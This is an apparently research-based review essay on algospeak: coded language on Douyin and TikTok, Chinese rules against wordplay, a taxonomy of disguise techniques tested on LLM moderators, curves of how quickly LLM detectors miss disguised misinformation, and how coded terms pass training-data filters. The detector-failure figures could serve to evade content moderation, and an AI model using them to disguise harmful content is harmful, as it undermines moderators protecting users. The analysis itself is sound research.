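Zhao had no record of what Douyin removed or demoted and didn't interview the creators. To infer their motives, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, commercial tools that creators use to check scripts for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the plain wording in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the captions through both tools. Cizhua most often flagged the words that creators had altered as uncivilised or violent language (21%). Check51 most often flagged them for a possible breach of advertising law or a similarity to known penalty cases (33%).

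The tools are a poor substitute for the creators' own account. Of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample, the two tools together flagged only 61. They also flagged words that creators had left unchanged about 4,000 times. A company that sells warnings has an incentive to issue many, and its customers may come to believe in rules that no platform enforces.

Douyin blames this kind of advice. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said that the word restrictions applied only to people selling goods on the platform, and that unofficial guides had spread the rumour that users needed to write "rice" (米, *mǐ*) for "money". Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what the platform moderates, and that users don't trust Douyin's assurances. This is plausible and resembles what TikTok creators told Steen and colleagues. But the study has no data on removals or reach,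 so it can't rule out that Douyin's creators were right about the restrictions.

### The puzzle of embedded advertisements

Some recaps contain an embedded advertisement, which the narrator reads out in the middle of the story. Zhao expected creators to be more careful in these videos and alter more words, because a creator who has promised a sponsor an audience has more money at stake if the platform hides the video.

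Videos with an embedded advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than those without, in a regression on 142,036 videos from 70 channels that controlled for caption length, the creator's following and each channel's usual habits. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the rate was 3.11 points lower. The paper's text calls this second figure an increase, but the coefficient in its results is negative. Followers and likes made no significant difference to the rate, and channels didn't measurably change their habits after their first advertisement.

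Videos with advertisements had more disguised superlatives, but fewer disguised words for police, weapons and killing, than other videos from the same channels on the same day. The increase in superlatives makes sense because advertising law applies to sponsored passages. Zhao has no explanation for the decrease in the other disguised words. Sponsors may prefer captions that are easy to read, but the data can't show that.

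These findings come from 498 videos with advertisements, about one video in 400. Zhao reports no significance tests for the separate topics, and the rates for all videos in the same comparison differ from the paper's main figures. The overall fall is reasonably well supported, but the smaller differences between topics could easily be noise or error.

Film recaps are also an unusual genre. Many of the films have no licence in mainland China, so their narrators may be more nervous than people who post about pets or cooking. Creators who repost their work on YouTube may differ from those who don't.

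### Official campaigns against wordplay

In October 2024 the Chinese government targeted coded language itself. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces a notice dated 11 October, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign for the "standardised" use of language online. The campaign targeted distorted sounds, shapes and meanings, made-up slang and "bad memes", and the "abuse" of obscure expressions. The notice focused on the most visible parts of platforms, such as trending lists and home pages, and gave the healthy development of children as a main reason.

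PEN International's *China* took the notice to be about the euphemisms, puns and codewords that people use to get round censorship. The official explanation may be sincere, since much youth slang has nothing to do with politics and the ministry also had schools in mind. A newspaper commentary by 木须虫, a civil servant, describes a separate ministry notice that told schools to avoid improperly using homophones in formal writing and public settings. HRIC (2024), a human rights group, reported that Chinese users complained that censors and platforms had suppressed so many words that people had no choice but to use abbreviations, variant characters and homophones.

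The regulator has since targeted the mood of posts as well as their wording. In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against content that stirs up hostility or amplifies pessimism, as Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes. Such campaigns can make new subjects risky to discuss even when they don't mention wordplay.

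Part of the language policy has also become permanent law. A revised law on standard Chinese took effect on 1 January 2026, and according to Xinhua's *China revises law on standard spoken, written Chinese language* (2025), one of its aims is to regulate language use in cyberspace. A side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts by Wei (2025), *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)*, shows that online audiovisual programmes and online publications, including games, must now use standard Chinese as their basic language. Several authorities, including the internet regulator, can order corrections, and those who refuse face a warning or public criticism. The law doesn't mention ordinary social media posts. Whether a film recap with "j察" in its captions breaks the law depends on what officials count as an audiovisual programme and how much non-standard wording they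 will tolerate.

Rules that took effect on 1 March 2026 bar platforms from pushing lawful material to minors if it could harm them. Digital Policy Alert's *China* explains that this material includes undesirable internet slang. A slang term can therefore lose part of its audience because of its form, even if what it refers to is legal.

### Legal pressure and commercial platforms

Chinese users can't expect the pressure to ease as it did when Meta reversed its policy on political content, because Chinese platforms can't opt out of their legal duty to censor, and their domestic competitors have the same duty. Penalties can also include arrest. A code can therefore stay useful for years where censors are slow, but users need a new one for the same subject whenever censors catch up, as happens with the anniversary of 4 June.

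Stronger pressure doesn't necessarily produce more coded language. Zhao's dictionary contains hardly any variants of President Xi Jinping's name and little about LGBTQ subjects. The genre is part of the reason, but Zhao suspects that creators avoid such topics altogether because the risk outweighs any gain. If so, coded language is most common where penalties worry people without silencing them, and a count of coded terms will understate censorship where it is harshest.

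For these reasons, the Chinese evidence is a poor guide to the coded language that would develop on TikTok or YouTube elsewhere. A commercial platform can change most of its rules overnight and usually can't impose a penalty worse than a ban. Chinese also has 29 characters to a syllable, and English has no equivalent. The film recaps come closest to the Western case, since their creators were mostly disguising violence and sales talk in response to what they believed a company's rules were. The deletions that King and colleagues recorded in 2011 came from a different system, in which the state was trying to stop people from gathering.

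Cross-posting makes the two even harder to separate. A creator who makes one version of a video for every platform has to satisfy the strictest, so the captions on YouTube were probably written to satisfy Douyin's rules. Someone comparing platforms to find out why a word was altered would see the altered word on YouTube and could wrongly conclude that YouTube's rules, or its users' fear of them, caused the change.

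## Classifying disguises and measuring what they cost in clarity

Firoozfar and colleagues classify coded language by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, not by its subject or the writer's reason for hiding it. For example, the Chinese "rice bunny" and the English "seggs" refer to unrelated subjects, but they are similar under this scheme because readers decode both by saying them aloud.

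Sorting disguises by technique works better than sorting them by subject or motive. Techniques last much longer than individual coded words. The letter swaps of 1980s leetspeak, for example, still appear in TikTok captions. A list sorted by subject doesn't help when people start to disguise a new subject, and motive rarely shows in the text of a post.

### Eleven classes of disguise

Firoozfar and colleagues took candidate categories from six earlier schemes and from linguistic theory, then tried them on 300 posts. They added categories for expressions that fit none of these, such as harmless phrases that share their initials with a forbidden one, and merged categories that overlapped. They stopped when another 300 posts required no new class. The final scheme has 11 classes, divided into 33 sub-classes.

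| Class | How readers recover the meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | They see past changed or masked letters | "dr\*g" for drug |
| Phonetic substitution | They sound it out | "not see" for Nazi |
| Formal compression | They expand initials or a shortened word | "DV" for domestic violence |
| Formal encoding systems | They apply a fixed rule | Pig Latin |
| Conventional sign reassignment | They know the agreed second meaning | "accountant" for sex worker |
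| Morpho-lexical encoding | They take a newly built word apart | "covidiot", from Covid and idiot |
| Referential alias encoding | They know whom a nickname refers to | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos |
| Semantic circumlocution | They infer it from a softer or vaguer phrase | "passed away" for died |
| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | They follow a likeness or an association | "snow" for cocaine |
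| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | They interpret an emoji or other symbol | "deew" with a left-arrow emoji, for weed |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | They know another language or script | "muerte", Spanish for death |

The sub-classes separate techniques that look similar but that readers must decode in different ways. Orthographic transformation, for example, covers lookalike characters, masked letters, inserted spaces or punctuation, and numbers that spell a word when turned upside down.

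An expression can belong to several classes at once. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues found in their main collection of posts, 257 (14.8%) combined two or more. To understand "161" as Anti-Fascist Action, a reader has to replace each digit with the letter at that position in the alphabet, which gives AFA, and then expand the initials. New codes can therefore be new combinations of old techniques, which a broad taxonomy can describe without another category. A new technique would still require a revision, and the researchers have no settled procedure for deciding when to make one.

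The taxonomy ignores motive, so it can't separate algospeak from ordinary euphemism, which is why "passed away" is in the table. The researchers also couldn't ignore subject matter entirely. When they asked language models to find coded language, they told the models to mark an expression only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation.

### Whether the taxonomy helps a detector

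The test used 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Firoozfar and colleagues chose some at random and found others by searching for known coded terms and related phrases, so the share of coded posts in the collection doesn't show how common they are online. Two annotators marked coded posts and phrases before assigning any classes, which kept them from counting a post as coded merely because it fitted the scheme. They agreed closely on which posts were coded. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85.

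Three language models then classified the posts using the new taxonomy, each of four older ones, or no taxonomy. The instructions and the four worked examples stayed the same. Among the sources of the older taxonomies, *Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorted Chinese aliases for people and other named things, and Calhoun and Fawcett described self-censorship on TikTok. Fillies and Paschke (2024) sorted 69 algospeak terms into seven classes, and Leal-Arenas and Corizzo (2024) listed nine strategies. The table gives the share of posts that each model correctly classified as coded or not.

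| Categories in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| Calhoun and Fawcett | 0.769 | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Fillies and Paschke | 0.794 | 0.817 | 0.807 |
| Leal-Arenas and Corizzo | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.803 |
| Firoozfar and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.828 |

For comparison, the better of two conventional classifiers, trained on labelled posts and tested on posts found through other keywords, reached only 0.684.

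GPT-5.4's gain in accuracy from 0.785 to 0.843 means about 116 more correct decisions in 2,000. With the taxonomy, it found roughly 150 more of the 896 coded posts but raised about 36 more false alarms. The trade-off was worse when the model had to mark the coded phrases themselves. Recall rose by 14 points to 62.3%, but precision fell by 8.4 points to 70.7%. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore suggest using the taxonomy for a first screening, then judging intent and harm separately before anyone imposes a penalty.

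The gain was also uneven. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's extra correct decisions were on Bluesky posts, which made up less than a third of the collection. On TikTok, its accuracy was 82.7% with the new taxonomy and 82.3% with the best older one. Sonnet 4.6 already did well without any categories and gained only one point overall.

All three models did worse with two of the older taxonomies than with no taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues blame gaps in coverage, and a model could plausibly mistake a partial list for a complete one. Their figures for rule-based codes fit this explanation. Without categories, GPT-5.4 recognised 58.7% of the posts that contained such codes, compared with 31.7% with Calhoun and Fawcett's categories and 95.2% with the new ones. But this comparison favours the new taxonomy, because the annotators used its classes to decide which posts counted as rule-based.

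However, coverage can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also removed one class at a time from the prompt, and accuracy fell every time, by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Removing the cross-linguistic class lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts, but only 10 posts in the collection contained a cross-linguistic disguise, so most of the loss must have come from posts without one. GPT-5.4 seems to be sensitive to the wording or length of the prompt in ways largely unrelated to what the categories cover.

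A second test used 800 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which Wan, Li and Huang (2026) had independently collected and labelled for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. Chinese-speaking customers had used codes to complain about businesses abroad. Firoozfar and colleagues didn't adapt their taxonomy to Chinese, but it again gave the best results. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.0%, Sonnet 4.6's from 71.9% to 80.7%, and DeepSeek V4's from 54.9% to 62.9%. This test is better evidence for sorting by technique than the English one was, because the labels came from other people. But all four older taxonomies also beat the prompt without categories in this test, so a narrow taxonomy isn't always worse than none.

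### The trade-off between hiding and staying clear

A taxonomy describes what kind of disguise a writer used but not how far the writer can take it. If a writer replaces one word in a sentence, both people and a detector may still understand it, but if the writer replaces every word, neither may. Fillies and colleagues propose that detectors and readers both do worse as the disguise gets heavier, and that algospeak works in the range where the detector fails but most readers still understand.

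They call the upper end of this range the majority-understandable modulation, or MUM. "Modulation" is the amount of disguise, which they measure by counting the important words a writer has replaced. For a single statement, the threshold is the smallest number of replacements at which fewer than half of a given audience can work out the meaning. The MUM is the average of these thresholds over many statements.

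Fillies and colleagues model the share of readers who understand with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs downward from 1 to 0:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *m*)))

Here *d* is the number of replaced words, *k* is the steepness of the fall, and *m* is the midpoint. When *d* equals *m*, the exponential is 1, so half of the readers understand.

The midpoint depends on the audience's "common ground", Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge that people in a conversation share. Readers who have more of it can see through more disguise, which moves the whole curve to the right. For example, someone who knows the code "accountant" can follow a sentence that a stranger would take literally. Shared knowledge also grows with use, so the same statement can have a higher threshold a few months later. A single threshold for "the public" would therefore mean little.

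### An experiment with seven language models

To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of Covid-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. They checked that GPT-4o recognised the sentences as misinformation and had it pick the six words in each that mattered most to its decision. A researcher then made five versions of each sentence for each of seven kinds of disguise, replacing from one to five of these words, starting with the most important. The disguises included altered spellings, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases and code words. This produced 700 disguised statements (20 × 7 × 5).

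Seven language models did two tasks with these statements. In the detection task, they judged whether a statement contained misinformation. In the reconstruction task, which stood in for human understanding, they tried to restore the original words. The researchers counted a reconstruction as correct if its similarity score was above 95%.

For detection they fitted the same curve with the sign reversed, so that it gives the share of statements the detector misses:

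*M*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*d* − *m*)))

With code words, ordinary words that take on a hidden meaning, the fitted slope for GPT-4o-mini was 1.48 and the midpoint was 2.71 words. For two and four replacements, that gives:

*M*(2) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.05)) ≈ 0.26

*M*(4) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.91)) ≈ 0.87

The curve thus predicts that GPT-4o-mini will miss about 26% of statements with two code words and 87% of those with four. In the experiment, it missed 80% of those with four. With only 20 statements, the seven-point gap amounts to fewer than two statements, so the fit is reasonable.

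Altered and phonetic spellings had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini still detected more than 80% of statements in which five words had been misspelled in familiar ways, such as "@" for "a". These substitutions are so common that language models recognize them easily.

Detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. The general direction is therefore fairly well supported, at least for these sentences, but the exact thresholds are much less certain. For familiar misspellings, the fitted curve described GPT-4o-mini's results worse than a flat line, and the midpoint was the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Such a midpoint only means that the model never missed half of the statements within the tested range.

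Even the midpoint in the worked example is in doubt, because an appendix to the paper gives 3.70 for the same model and disguise. With that midpoint and a slope of 1.48, the model would have missed 61% of statements at four words, which is much further from the observed 80% than the worked example's result. The lower midpoint, from the worked example, is probably right, but Fillies and colleagues don't explain the difference.

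### Detection failed after reconstruction

The more serious difficulty is that 2.71 marks the point at which models stop detecting misinformation, not the point at which readers stop understanding the text. Fillies and colleagues define the MUM by what readers understand, but then use the same name for this detection point. GPT-4o-mini's midpoint for reconstructing code words was only 0.85 replacements, and the model restored even a single code word in only about 40% of cases.

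For algospeak to work, readers must still understand it at a level of disguise where the detector fails. With code words, reconstruction failed before detection in all seven models, the reverse of the order the theory requires. GPT-4o-mini often flagged a statement as misinformation even when it couldn't restore the missing words, presumably because the rest of the sentence revealed the claim.

The paper's formula for the writer's best disguise multiplies the share of readers who understand by the share of statements the detector misses. With one code word, about 40% of reconstructions succeeded, and the detection curve implies that GPT-4o-mini missed about 7% of statements, so the product is about 3%. With two code words, the detector missed more, but the fitted curve for reconstruction is close to zero, so the product is too.

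Reconstruction by a language model is probably a bad measure of what people understand. Taken literally, these numbers mean that code words are almost useless for algospeak, yet "accountant" has worked well for years. The researcher made up the code words for the experiment, so no community had learned them. The scoring was also stricter than ordinary reading, in which people can follow a claim about vaccines without knowing whether the missing word was "vaccine", "jab" or "shot".

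The experiment also didn't measure how often the models would flag true statements with the same disguises, because all 20 sentences were misinformation. A model that treated every strange sentence about Covid as suspicious would therefore have scored very well on detection.

### Models as stand-ins for readers

Experiments with people confirm that understanding depends heavily on the audience. In *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) asked several groups about the meanings and harmful uses of 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use online. "Let him cook", for instance, can praise a skilled player or mock a bad one.

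| Group | Basic meaning | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 92% |
| 18 parents | 68% | 35% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72% | 38% |
| Four language models | 58–68% | 32–42% |

The expressions were mostly slang, not algospeak, and the groups were small. The young users also had an advantage, because the researchers scored answers against meanings that young users had validated. Focus groups with 24 participants of the same age, possibly the same people, had helped establish how the terms were used. Still, the gap between the young users and the adults is too large for this advantage to be the only cause.

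In that study the models did about as well as the adults. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada et al., 2026), models did far better than human outsiders. The researchers used keywords related to cybercrime and other harmful activity to find Discord servers, which are group chats, and picked 100 messages from them that looked hard to understand. Three graduate students in Japan wrote down what they thought each message meant, and other students compared these answers with an agreed interpretation that an expert had reviewed.

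The students matched the agreed meaning in 2.7 cases out of 100 on average when they saw only the message, and in 5.3 when they also saw the 20 messages before and after it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, matched 37 without context and 58 with the same surrounding messages. The students reached 62.7 once they could read the whole channel and use web searches, dictionaries and a language model. That last figure is probably too high, because the same three students had agreed on the reference interpretations after discussing their answers.

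These students were not native English speakers, and native speakers might have done much better with the slang. The model's training data presumably included some of it, but the model still failed where the meaning was local. In "How much djs left?", "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store, but the model interpreted it as something to do with discounts.

A language model can therefore overestimate or underestimate what readers understand. It may correctly interpret a widely used code that most outsiders don't know, and fail to interpret one that every member of a small group knows. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the model's score.

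### What a study with human readers would measure

Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that their idea still needs experiments with people. The most important measurement would be whether readers recover the claim, not the exact words. Okatsu and colleagues use a workable method in which participants explain the message in their own words, and judges who don't know where an answer came from mark it as a match, a partial match or a mismatch. Asking people whether they understood would not be enough, because the students in that study were almost as confident when they were wrong (about 76% on average) as when they were right (about 79%).

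Researchers would have to estimate a separate curve for each audience, such as a post's intended readers, strangers on the same platform, and moderators. They would need to ask participants beforehand which codes they already knew, because that shared knowledge should shift the curve. Some participants should see the post alone, and others should see it with the surrounding conversation. No participant should see two versions of the same sentence, since the plainer one would reveal what the other means.

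The disguises should come from real posts on several subjects and in several languages. The Covid experiment always replaced the most important word first, so the number of replaced words and their importance rose together. Replacing words in random order would separate their effects. The sample would also have to be much larger, because with 20 statements, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

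The detector would have to judge the same posts, along with harmless posts that use the same disguises, so that researchers can measure false alarms as well as misses. If Fillies and colleagues are right about algospeak, the midpoint for its intended readers should be clearly higher than the detector's, and also higher than the midpoint for strangers. Repeating the test with the same audience some months later would show how quickly that audience's midpoint moves as people learn the codes.

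## Tracing coded language into training data

Language models learn coded language by seeing it used, so a model's knowledge of algospeak depends on which posts and pages its developers kept in the training data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A TikTok caption can enter the archive only if the archive's crawler can reach the page, or if somebody repeats the caption on a blog, forum or news site. No published audit seems to have measured how much algospeak enters in either way.

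### From web page to token

Developers discard most of what they download. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical sequence, used to prepare training text for the Falcon models. The developers first rejected pages by address alone, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. They then extracted the text, identified its language, filtered out poor documents and lines, and removed duplicates. They discarded about half of the documents because they weren't in English, and 24% of the rest because of low quality.

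A coded post can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The best-documented rules are those of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its makers removed lines with no closing punctuation or fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be English. The punctuation rule would remove a caption such as "he unalived himself fr", and heavy respelling could lower a page's language score. Coded language should therefore survive mainly in longer, punctuated text, such as blog posts, forum threads and articles about slang, though this is an inference from the rules.

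A tokeniser then splits the surviving text into tokens for pretraining. This step preserves rare spellings. If the tokeniser has no entry for "seggs", it breaks the word into smaller pieces, and the model can still learn its meaning from the words around it.

### What a word list removes

C4's makers also removed every page that contained any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without this step. The step cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed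 word.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora.

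A keyword blocklist can increase the share of coded language in a corpus, because it removes pages that contain the plain word and keeps those that use only the substitute. Suppose that, of 1,000 pages about sex, 900 use only "sex", 80 use both "sex" and "seggs", and 20 use only "seggs". A list that contains only "sex" removes 980 pages. The number of pages with "seggs" falls from 100 to 20, but their share rises from 10% to 100%. The removed pages include any that use both words to explain what "seggs" means, so a model trained on the rest would have to work out the meaning from context.

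Nobody appears to have measured this effect for algospeak. Researchers can't use C4 to measure it for TikTok's vocabulary, because the snapshot predates the earliest known TikTok example of "unalive" by almost two years. They could still count older disguises, such as leetspeak, in the versions of C4 with and without the list. The effect is probably weaker for "unalive" anyway, because the list is mostly sexual terms and pages containing "kill" would usually be kept too.

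Newer audits show that hidden meanings get past the filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from Common Crawl through four filters, including the C4 list, and then through three guardrails, which are models that check text for harm when a chatbot is in use. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail put 2,948 in its category for toxic content and harmful representation. All four filters also passed a sentence in which a woman offers "a very exclusive service" to a courteous man, while two guardrails rated it unsafe and the third rated it controversial. The phrase is an old commercial euphemism, not algospeak, but a word list misses both because the words they use are not on it.

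The filters also removed too much. Two students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed.

Even filtered corpora contain toxic text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another cleaned corpus, and put the toxic share of these corpora at 2.1% to 4.1%. In a test against human labels, their method missed about a fifth of the toxic pages, which could easily include coded hostility.

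*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) lists filtering by web address and using a classifier as the two main alternatives to word lists. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared several classifiers on Common Crawl text and found that one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged. They also tested filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source. A filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the toxic ones, so it slightly increased the toxic share. A post full of algospeak looks little like Wikipedia, so it might be removed more often, but the study didn't test that.

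Outsiders usually can't find out which of these methods a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality text but gives little detail.

### What a tokeniser's vocabulary reveals

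A tokeniser's vocabulary gives some indirect evidence of what was in an undisclosed corpus. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Tokens that form earlier get lower ID numbers and are generally more frequent than later ones.

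Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to GPT-4o in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025). OpenAI also used GPT-4o's vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5. A panel of six experts labelled 773 (46.6%) of its Chinese tokens with more than two characters as "polluted". Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. The other 95 related to online videos and games or were odd phrases, such as "leave something for the master".

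The definition of a polluted token is broad, covering anything undesirable, uncommon or useless in mainstream Chinese, so "watch online" and "free video" count. Even so, GPT-4's older vocabulary contained no polluted tokens, and the vocabularies of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek contained 48 and 17, or 1% or less of their long Chinese tokens.

Most of this is spam, and only part of it is worded to evade moderation. The names of lotteries and betting sites are open advertising. "Green grass" (青青草) is closer to coded language, because it looks harmless but is the name of a well-known pornographic app. The study's categories don't separate disguised terms from open advertising, so the 773 tokens can't show how much coded language was in the corpus. A coded term may also have been in the corpus without getting its own token, because the tokenizer leaves rarer words split into pieces.

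To estimate how common the spam was, Zhang and colleagues used Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. They trained tokenisers on open corpora, where they could count every token, and fitted a curve relating a token's ID number *i* to its frequency *F*:

*F*(*i*) = e^*a* × *i*^*b*

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with intercept *a* and slope *b*. Real tokens scatter around it, so the researchers fitted a median line and an upper and lower bound. To check the method, they estimated how much of the Chinese text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was polluted. Their estimate of 3.13% was the right order of magnitude, but almost one and a half times the true figure of 2.14%.

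They then applied it to the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token number 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The curve implied that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese training text. A page about her consists mostly of other words, so the researchers divided this by the name's share of the text on such pages in Common Crawl:

0.000085% / 0.017% ≈ 0.5%

The 0.017% here is calculated from the paper's other two figures. Pages related to this one name made up an estimated 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

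Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate by mixing such pages into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and training a new tokeniser. The name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and higher or lower rates gave a worse match. But the Pile is mostly English, so the test supports a rate of 0.5% for a whole corpus. The estimate was for only the Chinese part, which could be much smaller than the whole.

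Another of the paper's comparisons is probably misleading. It states that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello" (您好), but the two tokens have almost the same rank, so their frequencies on the curve should be almost the same too. The paper's formula for shares of text multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which would account for nearly all of the difference.

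### Common in the corpus, poorly understood

A model can have a token for a phrase and still not understand it. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT models to explain and repeat both normal and polluted tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary.

| Task | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, polluted | GPT-4 Turbo, normal | GPT-4 Turbo, polluted |
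|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 88.0 | 43.7 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| Repeat | 96.0 | 54.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo splits the same phrases into several smaller, familiar tokens. It also explained the polluted phrases less well than the normal ones, so some of them must be obscure however they are tokenized. But it repeated all of them correctly, while GPT-4o failed to repeat almost half. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's difficulty comes from the single tokens rather than the subject matter.

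Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model saw these tokens often in pretraining but rarely in the later stages, when developers train it on selected examples of good answers. The model would then learn to associate the spam phrases with one another but not to explain them, and would reply to one with another. They briefly checked one news site in mC4 and found one gambling phrase 67 times, with the spam concentrated at the top and bottom of the page. This is weak evidence for the explanation because it comes from a single site.

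The same failure could have the opposite cause if OpenAI built the tokeniser from raw text and then cleaned the text before pretraining, leaving the model with tokens it had scarcely seen. Earlier research describes such "under-trained" tokens. In that case, the 0.5% estimate would describe the tokeniser's corpus but be weak evidence of what GPT-4o learned from. OpenAI hasn't published either corpus, so the cause remains unknown. Separate tests are needed to find out whether models understand current slang.

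### China's rules for training data

In China, developers have to screen for forbidden content before training as well as after it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, applies to services offered to the public. Providers must sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter all the remaining data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The forbidden categories include subversion, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

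An appendix on assessment describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. After filtering, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items checked manually must be acceptable, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. A related draft standard on pretraining data, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the requirements for the keyword library a formal part of the standard.

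If a provider uses the same keywords to filter the data and to run the automated check, a code missing from the keyword library will pass both. The manual check is more likely to catch the code if the reviewers know it. Weekly updates help with data that the provider hasn't used yet, but they can't remove a term from a model that has already learned it. It is also unclear how strictly the authorities can enforce the rules, a doubt that the main standard's translators raise because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

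### Models trained on censored text

Censorship affects training data even when the developer filters nothing, because crawlers miss deleted posts and cautious people don't write posts that might be deleted. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) examined an early case. After China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, the domestic substitute, Baidu Baike, grew much larger. Baidu Baike is censored, and its editors must register their real names. Researchers increasingly trained Chinese language software on it anyway because it offered more text, and for some tasks the results were better.

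Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" to mean what a model learns from censored text. They found evidence of it in every model they tested. The models gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than to prompts in the Simplified characters of mainland China.

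The state also adds text of its own, which can influence models that it doesn't regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, with articles from state-coordinated media, looking for shared five-word sequences. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. In audits of commercial models, they also found that questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

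A refusal to answer is weaker evidence about training data. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts. Deliberate training to refuse would explain this at least as well as censored training text would, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish a cause.

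None of these studies counted coded words. Censorship probably has the same one-sided effect as a word list, since a post that says "rice bunny" may stay up for some time after censors have removed posts tagged #MeToo. How many such posts a crawler saved would depend on whether it visited before censors started removing the pun too.

### Removing or keeping toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual case for filtering, that a model trained on abuse will produce abuse, overlooks what developers do after pretraining. A model that has seen a lot of toxic text may represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without damaging the model's other abilities.

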